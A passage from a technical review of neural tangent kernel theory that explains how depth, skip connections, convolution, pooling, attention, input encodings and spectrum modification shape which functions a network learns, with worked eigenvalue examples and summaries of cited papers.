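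Changing the optimizer can alter the order of learning without changing the architecture. In *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks by Modifying the Kernel's Spectrum*, Geifman, Barzilai and colleagues (2023) multiply the vector of training errors by an $n\times n$ matrix $S$ before each gradient step. With kernel matrix $K$, the errors then shrink at rates set by the eigenvalues of $KS$ instead of $K$. Choosing $S=K^{-1}$ makes all components shrink at the same rate. They prove that in the infinite-width limit, training to completion still gives the same function as ordinary gradient descent. The method therefore removes the spectral bias in training time but not in the network's final predictions. Stopping early would give different functions under the two methods.

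### Very deep networks

Each ReLU layer brings the representations of different inputs closer together. When the angle between two representations is small, each layer adds about $1/(3\pi)$ to its reciprocal, so after a large number $L$ of layers the angle is roughly $3\pi/L$, whatever it was at the start. Two inputs at right angles end up about 5° apart after 100 layers. Substituting this $3\pi/L$ behavior into the NTK recursion shows that the scaled kernel tends to 1/4 for any two different inputs and stays at 1 for identical ones.

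Ridgeless regression with this limiting kernel is easy to solve. At every input outside the training set it predicts

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_iy_i}{n+3},$$

which is close to the average label and doesn't depend on $x$. The kernel matrix remains invertible, so the network fits every training label and has still learned nothing about other inputs. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the sign of the prediction is the majority vote of the training set.

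Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler found in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Consistency for Classification* (2023) that majority vote is one of three possible outcomes for infinitely wide and deep classifiers, and that the activation function determines which one occurs. Another is the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns the label of the closest training example. It arises when similarities shrink to zero at very unequal rates as depth increases. For instance, with the activation $h_2(z)=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, each layer squares the similarity in the NNGP kernel. After five layers, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.034 and 0.0008, so the nearer example has 43 times the weight of the other, and each further layer squares this ratio.

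The remaining outcome is a weighted vote in which a training example's weight grows without limit as the test input approaches it. Some such classifiers are consistent, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest achievable rate as the training set grows. Extreme depth can therefore work for classification, where only the sign of the output matters, even though it ruins regression. The activation functions that achieve consistency are simple but differ from the usual ones such as ReLU.

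These limits take the width to infinity first. Hanin and Nica (2020) showed that if depth becomes large relative to width, the empirical NTK at initialization varies between random draws by more than its mean, so the infinite-width formula no longer describes any single network. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) keep the width much larger than the depth and let the depth increase with the size of the dataset. They prove that a ReLU network's output stays well behaved and non-trivial if the depth grows slowly enough and training stops at a suitable time. Earlier results assumed that the inputs come from a distribution with a density, but theirs holds for any set of distinct points on the sphere. In effect, the collapse comes from sending depth and training time to infinity while the dataset stays fixed.

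St-Arnaud and colleagues also dispute the view that hidden representations stay fixed in the kernel limit. Each unit in the last hidden layer changes by a vanishing amount, but they find that the change in the whole layer does not vanish. This agrees with the scaling in the first section, where $m$ units each change by order $1/\sqrt m$. But the layer's activation vector has a length of order $\sqrt m$, so the relative change still goes to zero.

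### Skip connections

A residual network adds each block's output to the block's input instead of replacing it: $h_l=h_{l-1}+\alpha\,V\sigma(Wh_{l-1})$, where $V$ and $W$ are random weight matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new branch. For ReLU, with the weights scaled so that the branch has the same variance as its input when $\alpha=1$, the similarity between two representations follows

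$$u_l=\frac{u_{l-1}+\alpha^2\kappa_1(u_{l-1})}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

One residual block thus moves the similarity only a fraction $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ as far as an ordinary layer would. With $\alpha=1$, the collapse described in the previous section still happens, but at half the speed. With $\alpha^2=1/L$, all $L$ blocks together move the similarity about as far as one ordinary layer. Two inputs at right angles are then still about 75° apart after 100 blocks, compared with 5° in the plain network.

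In *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Belfer, Geifman and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the NTK for residual networks also fall as $k^{-p}$, so skip connections leave the function space unchanged. Depending on the balance between the skip connection and the residual branch, the kernel either becomes more sharply peaked with depth or keeps a stable shape. Tirer, Bruna and Giryes found in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (2020) that, with ReLU, the residual kernel gives smoother interpolation than the plain one. A kernel with a blunter corner at its peak has this effect because it puts less weight on high frequencies.

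In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) use shortcuts to obtain a fixed kernel from infinite depth instead of infinite width. Every few layers, a shortcut leads straight to the output, which sums these contributions. They prove that the kernel converges as depth grows and stays fixed during training under certain conditions. Its smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the input dimension, which rules out a collapse to zero. The proofs limit the size of every weight matrix, and the shortcuts bypass the later hidden layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary residual networks. In experiments, the new kernel performed about as well as the usual NTK, which gives no evidence yet that a kernel derived from depth captures more of what deep networks do.

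### Whether random networks favour simple functions

A separate argument is that the bias is already present in networks with random weights, before any training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) drew many networks at random, thresholded their outputs to get yes-or-no functions, and counted how often each function appeared. They found that a few simple functions appeared far more often than the rest, and proposed this simplicity bias as an explanation of why networks generalize.

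Yang and Salman objected that the experiments had used only ReLU networks. In the wide limit, a random network is a draw from a Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, so it equals $\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\omega_i\phi_i$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\phi_i$ are the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions and the $\omega_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. If one eigenvalue makes up most of the sum of the eigenvalues, nearly every draw looks like its eigenfunction. For ReLU networks on high-dimensional inputs, the constant function's eigenvalue is 32% of that sum with one hidden layer and 87% with ten, so deep random ReLU networks are simple mostly because they are almost constant.

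Other activations can do the opposite. With the S-shaped function erf and very large weights, each unit acts almost like a switch between $-1$ and $1$, and each layer changes a similarity $u$ to $\frac2\pi\arcsin u$. After ten such layers, a similarity of 0.9 between two inputs falls to 0.015, while in a ReLU network it rises to 0.96. The deep erf network therefore gives nearly independent outputs even for similar inputs. Yang and Salman describe its random functions as white noise, for which the eigenvalues are equal and no function is favoured over any other.

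They do prove a weak form of simplicity bias that holds for every activation function. On strings of signs, each eigenfunction is a product of some of the signs, and its degree is the number of signs multiplied. Among eigenfunctions whose degrees are all even or all odd, a higher degree never has a larger eigenvalue. This is the ordering behind the parity example of the previous section. The eigenvalues can be equal, so the result doesn't guarantee a preference for lower degrees.

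Part of the disagreement is over what counts as simple. The parity of a whole string can be described in one line but has the highest possible degree, so a bias towards short descriptions would favour it and a bias towards low degree would not. The kernel's ordering is evidence only for a bias towards low degree.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), used the simplicity prior's dependence on weights and activation to vary the prior. They moved networks between the ordered regime, where layers pull inputs together, and the chaotic regime, where layers push them apart. They then combined the prior with the structure of the data to predict which functions trained networks would find. They argue that, for networks to succeed on structured data, the prior must favour simple functions strongly enough to offset the exponentially larger number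 of complex ones. This is compatible with Yang and Salman's result, since only particular architectures and initializations produce this preference. An argument that neural networks in general favour simple solutions therefore needs to specify the activation, depth and weight variance.

The bias of a fully trained network depends on the NTK, so it differs from the prior, which the NNGP kernel describes. With one hidden ReLU layer and high-dimensional inputs, the NNGP kernel has about 2% of its weight on degrees 3 and above, and the NTK has about 10%. Yang and Salman therefore predict that training every layer works better than training only the last for complex targets and worse for simple ones, and they report finding this.

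The table brings the choices together. The decay rates assume inputs spread uniformly over the sphere.

| Choice | Effect on the eigenvalues | Practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Biases in a network with one hidden ReLU layer | Odd degrees from 3 upwards become positive; decay stays at $k^{-p}$ | Include them unless the target is known to be even |
| More ReLU layers | Same decay; weight moves to higher degrees | Tune depth to the target's complexity, and expect small differences on easy image tasks |
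| Smooth activation | Decay faster than any power of $k$ | Use for smooth targets; fine detail may take impossibly long to learn |
| Purpose-built activation | Any power series with non-negative coefficients | Normalize the inputs; one hidden layer is enough |
| Extreme depth with ReLU | A constant plus an ever narrower peak | Increase depth only slowly with the dataset, and stop training early |
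| Skip connections with $\alpha^2\approx1/L$ | Same decay, with a blunter corner that stays stable | Use when a very deep network needs to keep inputs distinguishable |
| Deep erf network with large weights | Nearly equal eigenvalues | Expect little preference for simple functions |

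## Choosing convolution, pooling, attention and input encoding

A fully connected network doesn't use the positions of pixels in an image. Its kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the kernel matrix, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. This remains true whatever the depth, activation function or skip connections, but not with convolution, pooling or attention, which change the kernel's eigenfunctions as well as its eigenvalues. An input encoding also changes both, by transforming the inputs before they reach the network.

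### Kernels that compare patches

Let the input be a ring of $d$ pixels, and let $x_{(k)}$ be the patch of $s$ consecutive pixels that starts at pixel $k$. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. With one hidden layer of $m$ filters, the network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{md}}\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{k=1}^d v_{jk}\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_{(k)}),$$

where each filter $w_j$ has a separate output weight $v_{jk}$ for every position. Let $h$ be the NTK of a fully connected network that receives only $s$ pixels. As the number of filters grows, the NTK of the convolutional network becomes an average over positions:

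$$\Theta_{\text{local}}(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_k h\bigl(x_{(k)},x'_{(k)}\bigr).$$

It compares each patch of one image with the patch at the same position in the other.

Many networks instead average each filter's responses over all positions before the output layer, which is called global average pooling. Each filter then has a single output weight, and the kernel compares every patch with every other patch:

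$$\Theta_{\text{pool}}(x,x')=\frac1{d^2}\sum_{k,k'}h\bigl(x_{(k)},x'_{(k')}\bigr).$$

Shifting $x'$ around the ring only reorders the terms of this sum, so it doesn't change the pooled kernel's value. The local kernel may assign little similarity to an image and its shifted copy, because it compares an object in one with the background in the other.

### Why weight sharing vanishes without pooling

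The formula for $\Theta_{\text{local}}$ does not depend on weight sharing. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, derive the same kernel for a locally connected network, which has separate filters at every position. Sharing a filter makes its responses at positions $k$ and $k'$ correlated. But the output weights these responses by independent $v_{jk}$ and $v_{jk'}$, whose product averages to zero, so the correlation does not affect the kernel.

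Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that this happens to the NNGP kernel at any depth. Their recursion tracks a value $\mathcal K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x')$ for position $\alpha$ in one image and position $\alpha'$ in the other. A convolution with filters of size $2r+1$ averages these values while moving both positions together:

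$$\mathcal K_{\alpha,\alpha'}\;\to\;\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2r+1}\sum_{\beta=-r}^{r}\mathcal K_{\alpha+\beta,\alpha'+\beta},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and biases. The activation function then acts through the same Gaussian average as in a fully connected network. When $\alpha=\alpha'$, every term on the right also compares matching positions, so these entries never depend on the others. If the output layer gives each position its own weights, the final kernel needs only the matching entries. Removing weight sharing sets the remaining entries to zero, which makes no difference to the result.

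Pooling sums the entries for all pairs of positions, which restores the effect of weight sharing. It also makes predictions invariant to translation, apart from edge effects. Pooling has no effect in a locally connected network because the cross-position entries are zero.

If the output weights at positions $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ have correlation $c_{\alpha\alpha'}$, the final kernel is proportional to $\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}c_{\alpha\alpha'}\mathcal K_{\alpha,\alpha'}$. Independent weights give the local kernel, identical weights give global pooling, and intermediate correlations give kernels between the two. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that intermediate correlations worked best in their tests.

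Without pooling, weight sharing has no effect in the infinite-width limit. Novak and colleagues found that finite convolutional networks without pooling could outperform the corresponding kernels and locally connected networks when trained with large learning rates, and conjectured that weight sharing was part of the reason. An infinite-width kernel without pooling therefore can't explain what weight sharing contributes to a finite network.

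### Counting the functions to be learned

The gains from locality and pooling are easiest to calculate when each pixel is $+1$ or $-1$ and all $2^d$ inputs are equally likely. For a fully connected kernel, the eigenfunctions are products of pixels, and all $\binom d\ell$ products of $\ell$ pixels share an eigenvalue.

The local kernel gives weight only to products whose pixels fit inside one patch. The first pixel can be any of the $d$, and the other $\ell-1$ must come from the next $s-1$. If the patch covers less than half the ring, there are $d\binom{s-1}{\ell-1}$ such products. Global pooling merges the $d$ shifted copies of each product into one sum, leaving $\binom{s-1}{\ell-1}$ functions. The table gives the counts for 1,000 pixels and patches of 10. In the column for pooling alone, each filter covers the whole ring and the network averages over all shifts.

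| Degree $\ell$ | Fully connected | Pooling alone | Patches alone | Patches and pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 500 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 166,167 | 36,000 | 36 |
| 4 | $4.1\times10^{10}$ | $4.1\times10^{7}$ | 84,000 | 84 |
| Examples needed, in order of magnitude | $d^\ell$ | $d^{\ell-1}$ | $ds^{\ell-1}$ | $s^{\ell-1}$ |

The last row comes from *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021), which proves these sample sizes for kernel ridge regression in high dimension when the target is a shift-invariant sum of degree-$\ell$ functions of single patches. Pooling reduces the required sample size by a factor of $d$ at every degree. Small patches reduce it by a factor of $(d/s)^{\ell-1}$, which grows with the degree.

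Suppose the target is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_k x_kx_{k+1}$, which measures how often neighbouring pixels agree. With 10,000 examples, a fully connected kernel can recover at most $10{,}000/499{,}500\approx0.02$ of the target under the learnability budget, so its test error is at least 96% of the target's variance. For the kernel with patches and pooling, the target is one of only nine functions of degree 2.

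Even among products that fit inside a patch, the local kernel gives larger eigenvalues to those whose pixels are closer together. With patches of size 10, two neighbouring pixels share nine patches, while two pixels nine places apart share only one, so the product of the neighbouring pixels has nine times the eigenvalue.

Locality and pooling also make some targets impossible to learn. The product of two pixels ten or more places apart has eigenvalue zero under the local kernel, so the kernel cannot learn it from any number of examples. A globally pooled kernel likewise cannot learn any target that depends on where in the image a pattern occurs. These results assume a single convolutional layer and independent pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

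### Patch size and the learning curve

Favero and colleagues asked how fast the error falls as data accumulate when the pixels take continuous values. Their targets are sums of random functions, each of which depends on one patch of $t$ pixels and has a smoothness exponent $\alpha_t$. A larger exponent means a smoother function. For ridgeless regression with a kernel whose patches have size $s$, at least as large as $t$, they find an error of order

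$$n^{-\alpha_t/s}.$$

The number of pixels $d$ doesn't appear. The formula holds as long as $\alpha_t$ isn't too large compared with the smoothness of the kernel.

The exponent follows from counting frequencies. A function of $s$ pixels has on the order of $q^s$ Fourier components with frequency up to $q$, so $n$ examples are enough to learn frequencies up to about $n^{1/s}$. The target's variance beyond frequency $q$ falls as $q^{-\alpha_t}$, so substituting $q=n^{1/s}$ gives an error that falls as $n^{-\alpha_t/s}$. With $\alpha_t=1$, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples for patches of three pixels and 512 times as many for a fully connected kernel on nine pixels, where $s=d=9$.

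Choosing the patch size is therefore a compromise. If the patches are smaller than the target's, the error levels off above zero. If they are larger, the exponent still depends on $s$, not $t$, because the kernel cannot adapt to a target that uses fewer pixels than the patch contains.

The pooled and local kernels have the same exponent, but the local kernel needs more examples by a factor equal to the number of patches, since it has to learn the same function separately at every position. The paper therefore concludes that locality, not translation invariance, avoids the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of examples needed as inputs gain dimensions. This conclusion concerns only exponents, and with 1,000 positions, pooling still reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 1,000, which can easily decide whether a task is feasible.

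The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. Favero and colleagues assumed that the eigenfunctions behave like Gaussian variables and proved a lower exponent, also independent of $d$, for a ridge that shrinks slowly as data accumulate. In simulations, the predicted exponents already appeared with 100 to 1,000 examples, including for input distributions that the theorem doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, the error of local kernels also fell faster when their patches were smaller.

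### Pooling, data augmentation and averaged predictions

Pooling is one of several ways to build in an invariance. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) compares it with two others for fully connected kernels and general groups of transformations.

Data augmentation adds every shifted copy of each training image to the dataset. For a finite group of shifts, regression on the enlarged dataset gives the same function as regression with the invariant kernel on the original dataset. Augmentation therefore reduces the number of original images needed by the same factor of $d$, but it takes much more computation. With 10,000 images and 1,000 shifts, the augmented kernel matrix has $10^{14}$ entries, compared with $10^8$ for the invariant kernel.

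The other alternative is to train an ordinary kernel and then average its predictions over all shifts of the test image. Mei and colleagues prove that this brings no significant improvement. In the example of neighbouring pixels, the fully connected kernel recovers only 2% of the target, and averaging its predictions can't recover the rest.

The factor saved depends on how much smaller the space of invariant polynomials of a given degree is than the space of all polynomials of that degree. It is not in general the number of transformations. Mei and colleagues give the example of signals with only $d$ nonzero Fourier coefficients, which one can shift by any real distance. There are infinitely many shifts, but the saving is still a factor of $d$.

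Pooling over a window of $\omega$ neighbouring positions gives a milder bias. Suppose the target adds up the occurrences of a local pattern with a weight that varies around the ring and completes $j$ full cycles. Misiakiewicz and Mei show that local pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of such a function by a factor $\kappa_j$. Averaging over the window gives

$$\kappa_j=\frac1\omega\left|\sum_{r=1}^{\omega}e^{2\pi i jr/d}\right|^2.$$

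With $d=1{,}000$ and $\omega=100$, the factor is 100 for a pattern whose weight is the same at every position and about 40 for one whose weight goes through five cycles across the input. At ten cycles the factor is zero, because each window covers exactly one cycle, which averages to zero. The factors average to 1 over all $j$, so pooling makes slowly varying weights easier to learn only by making rapidly varying ones harder. Downsampling after pooling, which keeps one position in every few, barely affects the slowly varying functions as long as the gap between kept positions is no wider than the window.

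### Deep convolutional hierarchies

A single convolutional layer can't combine distant pixels, but deeper networks can. Their kernels rank functions by how many pixels interact and how far apart those pixels are.

A network with two levels is enough to see this. Split 1,000 pixels into $p=100$ separate patches of $s=10$, with a first layer that processes each patch and a second layer that combines the results. Ignoring weight sharing, the NNGP kernel has the form

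$$k(x,x')=h_2\Bigl(\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p h_1\bigl(x_i\cdot x'_i/s\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th patch and $h_1$ and $h_2$ come from the two layers. Expand both in power series and suppose that every degree is present. A product of $\ell$ pixels from one patch first appears in the term of degree $\ell$ in $h_1$, and passes through $h_2$ once, so its eigenvalue is of order $1/(ps^\ell)$. If the $\ell$ pixels lie in $\ell$ different patches, the product appears only in the term of degree $\ell$ in $h_2$. Its eigenvalue is of order $1/(ps)^\ell$, or $1/d^\ell$, the same as for a fully connected kernel. The NTK follows the same powers.

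| Product | Fully connected | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels, same patch | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| 3 pixels, same patch | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| 4 pixels, same patch | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| 2 pixels, different patches | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 pixels, three patches | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

A product of three nearby pixels now ranks above a product of two distant ones, the reverse of their order in the fully connected kernel. With a moderate amount of data, the network can learn complicated functions over short distances and simple ones over long distances, but not complicated functions over long distances.

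Xiao's *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) develops this ordering for convolutional networks of any depth. According to Misiakiewicz and Mei, it shows that a convolutional architecture reweights the eigenspaces, which changes how the network uses a limited number of examples. They also note that the proof requires patches that don't overlap, a strong assumption because patches overlap in most real networks.

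Depth also removes the need to guess the right patch size. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2023), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, proved that if a target depends only on small groups of adjacent pixels, the error of a deep convolutional kernel falls at a rate set by the size of those groups. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes this as adapting to the target's spatial scale. A kernel with one convolutional layer can't adapt because its patch size fixes the rate. The advantage of depth disappears for targets that depend on all the pixels together. These include the functions that random deep convolutional networks compute, which the 2023 paper found too rich to learn efficiently in high dimension.

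### Stability to small deformations

Objects in photographs stretch, tilt and bend as well as shift. Bietti and Mairal bounded how far such a change can move an image in the feature space of a convolutional ReLU network's NTK. Let a deformation move the point $u$ of an image by a displacement $\tau(u)$. For deformations that aren't too strong, the distance between the feature vectors of the original and deformed images is at most

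$$\Bigl(A\,\|\nabla\tau\|^{1/2}+B\,\|\nabla\tau\|+C\,\frac{\|\tau\|}{\sigma}\Bigr)\|x\|.$$

Here $\|\tau\|$ is the largest displacement, $\|\nabla\tau\|$ measures how much the displacement varies from place to place, and $\sigma$ is the width of the last pooling layer. As before, a function's value can change by at most this distance times the function's RKHS norm.

A pure translation has $\nabla\tau=0$, so only the last term remains, and wider pooling reduces it. Stretching an image by 1% gives $\|\nabla\tau\|=0.01$, whose square root is 0.1, so the guarantee is weak for small distortions. Shrinking the distortion to a quarter only halves the first term. The square root comes from the same corner in the ReLU kernel that lets a fully trained network learn high frequencies. If only the last layer is trained, the bound has no square-root term.

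The constants $A$ and $B$ grow roughly as the square of the depth, and also with patch size relative to the previous layer's pooling width. Bietti and Mairal therefore conclude that using small patches helps stability more than using few layers.

Bietti and Mairal measured these distances for a network with two convolutional layers on deformed images of digits. For small deformations, the distance from the original image grew faster under the NTK than under the last-layer kernel, as the bound suggests. The guarantee covers functions in the RKHS of the infinite-width kernel. A finite network's function doesn't belong to that space and may be less stable. They mention this as a possible source of vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause an error.

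### Attention

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, process a sequence of tokens such as words. In each attention head, every token $a$ has a query vector $q_a$ and a key vector $k_a$ of dimension $D$. The head calculates a score $G_{ai}=q_a\cdot k_i/\sqrt D$ for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into positive weights $\zeta_{ai}$ that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens.

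This arrangement breaks the usual infinite-width argument for a single head. With random, independent queries and keys, the scores and weights stay random however large $D$ becomes, so the head's output is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, which isn't Gaussian. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite Attention*, proved that the output does become a Gaussian process as the number of heads goes to infinity, because it is a sum of many independent terms. Dividing the scores by $D$ instead of $\sqrt D$ would also remove the randomness, but all the scores would go to zero and attention would become plain averaging.

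Let $\mathcal K_{ij}(x,x')$ be the NNGP kernel between token $i$ of one sequence and token $j$ of another. With many heads, an attention layer changes it, up to a constant, to

$$\mathcal K'_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\bigl[\zeta_{ai}(x)\,\zeta_{bj}(x')\bigr]\,\mathcal K_{ij}(x,x').$$

The attention kernel has a closed form if the scores themselves are used as weights, but not with the usual softmax. Because $\mathbb E[G_{ai}(x)G_{bj}(x')]=\mathcal K_{ab}\mathcal K_{ij}$, the kernel becomes $\mathcal K_{ab}\sum_{i,j}\mathcal K_{ij}^2$. Like global pooling, attention compares every token of one sequence with every token of the other, but the squares give close matches extra weight.

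Reordering either sequence leaves the sum over $i$ and $j$ unchanged. If the network also averages its outputs over all tokens, the kernel does not depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are indistinguishable. Networks avoid this by adding a position-dependent vector to each token. When these vectors are initialized as independent random draws, they increase $\mathcal K_{ab}$ only where $a=b$. The kernel then changes when one sequence is reordered, but not when both are reordered in the same way.

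That remaining symmetry produces a bias. Suppose a sequence has 1,000 tokens, each token carries a number, and the data distribution treats all positions alike. The average of the numbers is a single function that doesn't depend on order. The differences between individual tokens and the average give 999 independent functions, which have equal learnability by symmetry. Under the learnability budget, regression therefore needs at least 500 examples to recover half of any one of these functions, and this minimum grows in proportion to sequence length.

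Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, used the representation theory of permutations to extend this kind of argument to more complicated functions. They argue that infinitely wide transformers favour functions that depend less on token order, and derive how learnability changes with sequence length. Exact predictions require data that are symmetric under permutations. Text does not meet this condition, although they argue that the WikiText dataset is symmetric to a degree. Many language models also let each token attend only to earlier ones, which breaks the kernel's symmetry.

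### Fourier encodings for coordinates

A neural field represents a single image or scene as a function from a few coordinates to colour or density, and often has to reproduce very fine detail. When the inputs are raw coordinates, spectral bias makes this detail slow to learn.

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, used the NTK to explain why encoding the coordinates helps. The encoding replaces a coordinate vector $v$ with the values $a_j\cos(2\pi b_j\cdot v)$ and $a_j\sin(2\pi b_j\cdot v)$ for a list of frequencies $b_j$. The encoded vector has the same length for every $v$, and the inner product of two of them is

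$$\gamma(v)\cdot\gamma(v')=\sum_j a_j^2\cos\bigl(2\pi b_j\cdot(v-v')\bigr).$$

A fully connected NTK applied to these vectors thus depends only on $v-v'$ and treats every part of the image alike. The frequencies control how sharply the kernel falls off with distance.

In the two-layer ReLU network on the circle, for example, encoding position with frequency 1 alone gives the eigenvalues calculated earlier, including 0.5 at frequency 1 and 0.017 at frequency 4. With frequencies 1 and 4 in equal parts, the cosine between two encoded inputs is $u=\tfrac12\cos\theta+\tfrac12\cos4\theta$. The kernel's power series starts $\Theta=\tfrac1\pi+u+\tfrac{3}{2\pi}u^2$, and its linear term gives both frequencies an eigenvalue of about 0.25. The learning time drops from 175 to 12 for frequency 4 and rises from 6 to 12 for frequency 1.

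The squared term adds sums and differences of the two frequencies. Frequency 3, which this network couldn't learn before, gets an eigenvalue of about 0.07. The kernel still equals 2 for identical inputs, so the total weight hasn't changed and other eigenvalues must fall. The eigenvalue for frequency 2, for instance, falls from 0.158 to about 0.04.

Tancik and colleagues drew the frequencies at random from a Gaussian distribution and found that its spread had to suit the task. Too small a spread blurs the image, while too large a spread lets the network fit the training pixels but produces noise between them.

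Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Reboot*, still chose the number of frequency bands by experiment, using 20 for a neural field with five hidden layers of 256 units. They compared this field with NTK regression on a photograph of flowers, measuring peak signal-to-noise ratio, where each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a squared error ten times smaller. When both methods were trained on all the pixels, the kernel reached 102 dB and the field reached 32 dB after 1,000 training steps. This result is weak evidence about inductive bias, since ridgeless regression passes through every training point.

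Hiding a circle in the middle of the photograph gives a better test. Inside the circle the kernel scored 12 dB and the trained field 9 dB, so the kernel's squared error was about half as large. But the kernel filled the hole with a blur, which squared error favours over sharp detail in the wrong place, while the field produced flower-like shapes and textures. These results come from a single image and a field trained for only 1,000 steps. Mallak and colleagues then learned a shared starting point from other images, which supplies information that no fixed kernel on coordinates contains.

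### Changing the spectrum directly

An encoding changes the eigenvalues indirectly. Geifmann and colleagues, whose method for equalizing training speeds appeared in the previous section, also show how to set them directly. From a kernel $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$ they define a modified spectrum kernel

$$k_g(x,x')=\sum_i g(\lambda_i)\,\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x'),$$

where $g$ is any non-negative function that doesn't change too abruptly. This kernel rarely has a closed form. To approximate it, one computes the original kernel matrix on the training inputs together with the test input, replaces each eigenvalue $\hat\lambda_i$ with $g(\hat\lambda_i)$, and reassembles the matrix from the same eigenvectors. Geifmann and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact as the number of inputs grows, if the eigenfunctions are bounded.

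Adding a constant to every eigenvalue of the matrix reproduces kernel ridge regression, with the constant as the ridge. Other choices of $g$ can flatten the spectrum. In a test with a Laplace kernel on the sphere, the true function was zero, so the training labels were pure noise. Kernels with flatter spectra overfitted the noise less, which fits the earlier finding that a long tail of eigenvalues spreads the noise over many functions.

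For training a network, a practical choice of the matrix $S$ from their earlier method changes only the $k$ largest eigenvalues:

$$S=I-\sum_{i=1}^k\Bigl(1-\frac{g(\lambda_i)}{\lambda_i}\Bigr)v_iv_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are now the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Setting $g(\lambda_i)=\lambda_{k+1}$ lowers these eigenvalues to the level of the next one, which permits a much larger learning rate. On the circle, the eigenvalue of the constant function is about 290 times that of frequency 10, and ordinary gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to this ratio. In experiments on a circle, choosing $S=K^{-1}$ removed the usual quadratic growth with frequency and kept the number of steps nearly constant.

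With a ridge $\delta$, the regression weights under this method are $(K+\delta S^{-1})^{-1}y$. The term containing $S$ vanishes as $\delta$ goes to zero, so the method changes the final predictions only if training stops early or a ridge remains. Changing the predictions of a model trained to convergence without a ridge requires kernel regression with $k_g$.

The method also needs an $n\times n$ kernel matrix and some of its eigenvectors, and a full decomposition takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. The smallest eigenvalues are often so close to zero that modifying them is numerically unstable, which is a reason to keep $k$ small. Geifman and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

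A further restriction is that $g$ depends only on the eigenvalue, so functions that share an eigenvalue always get the same new one. In the fully connected kernel on 1,000 pixels, all 499,500 products of two different pixels share an eigenvalue, so no choice of $g$ can favour products of neighbouring pixels over products of distant ones. That requires a different architecture or input encoding.

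## Testing whether a trained network still follows its kernel

The eigenvalues in the previous sections are those of the network's kernel before training. They predict what the network learns only if that kernel stays nearly the same while the loss falls. Researchers call training lazy in that case, and rich, or feature-learning, when the hidden representations, and so the kernel, change substantially. The regime depends on how far the weights have to move to fit the labels. That distance depends largely on the scale of the network's output, so width alone doesn't determine the regime.

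### The output multiplier

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiplied a model's output by a factor $\alpha$ and studied what happens as $\alpha$ grows. They initialized the model so that its output was zero, and divided the loss by $\alpha^2$ so that a larger $\alpha$ wouldn't simply speed up training.

A two-layer network with a single hidden ReLU unit shows the effect. Let both its weights, $v$ and $w$, start at 1. For positive inputs, subtracting the initial output gives $f(x)=\alpha(vw-1)x$. To fit a single training example, $x=1$ with label 1, the network needs $vw=1+1/\alpha$. The two weights start equal and receive equal gradients, so both end at $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. Training therefore multiplies the kernel at $x=1$, which is $\alpha^2(v^2+w^2)$, by $1+1/\alpha$.

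| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Final weights | Final kernel, relative to initial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

The loss falls to zero in every row, and the error starts to shrink at the same rate. But with $\alpha=100$, a weight change of half a percent is enough to bring the loss to zero, because the multiplier turns a small change in the weights into a large change in the output.

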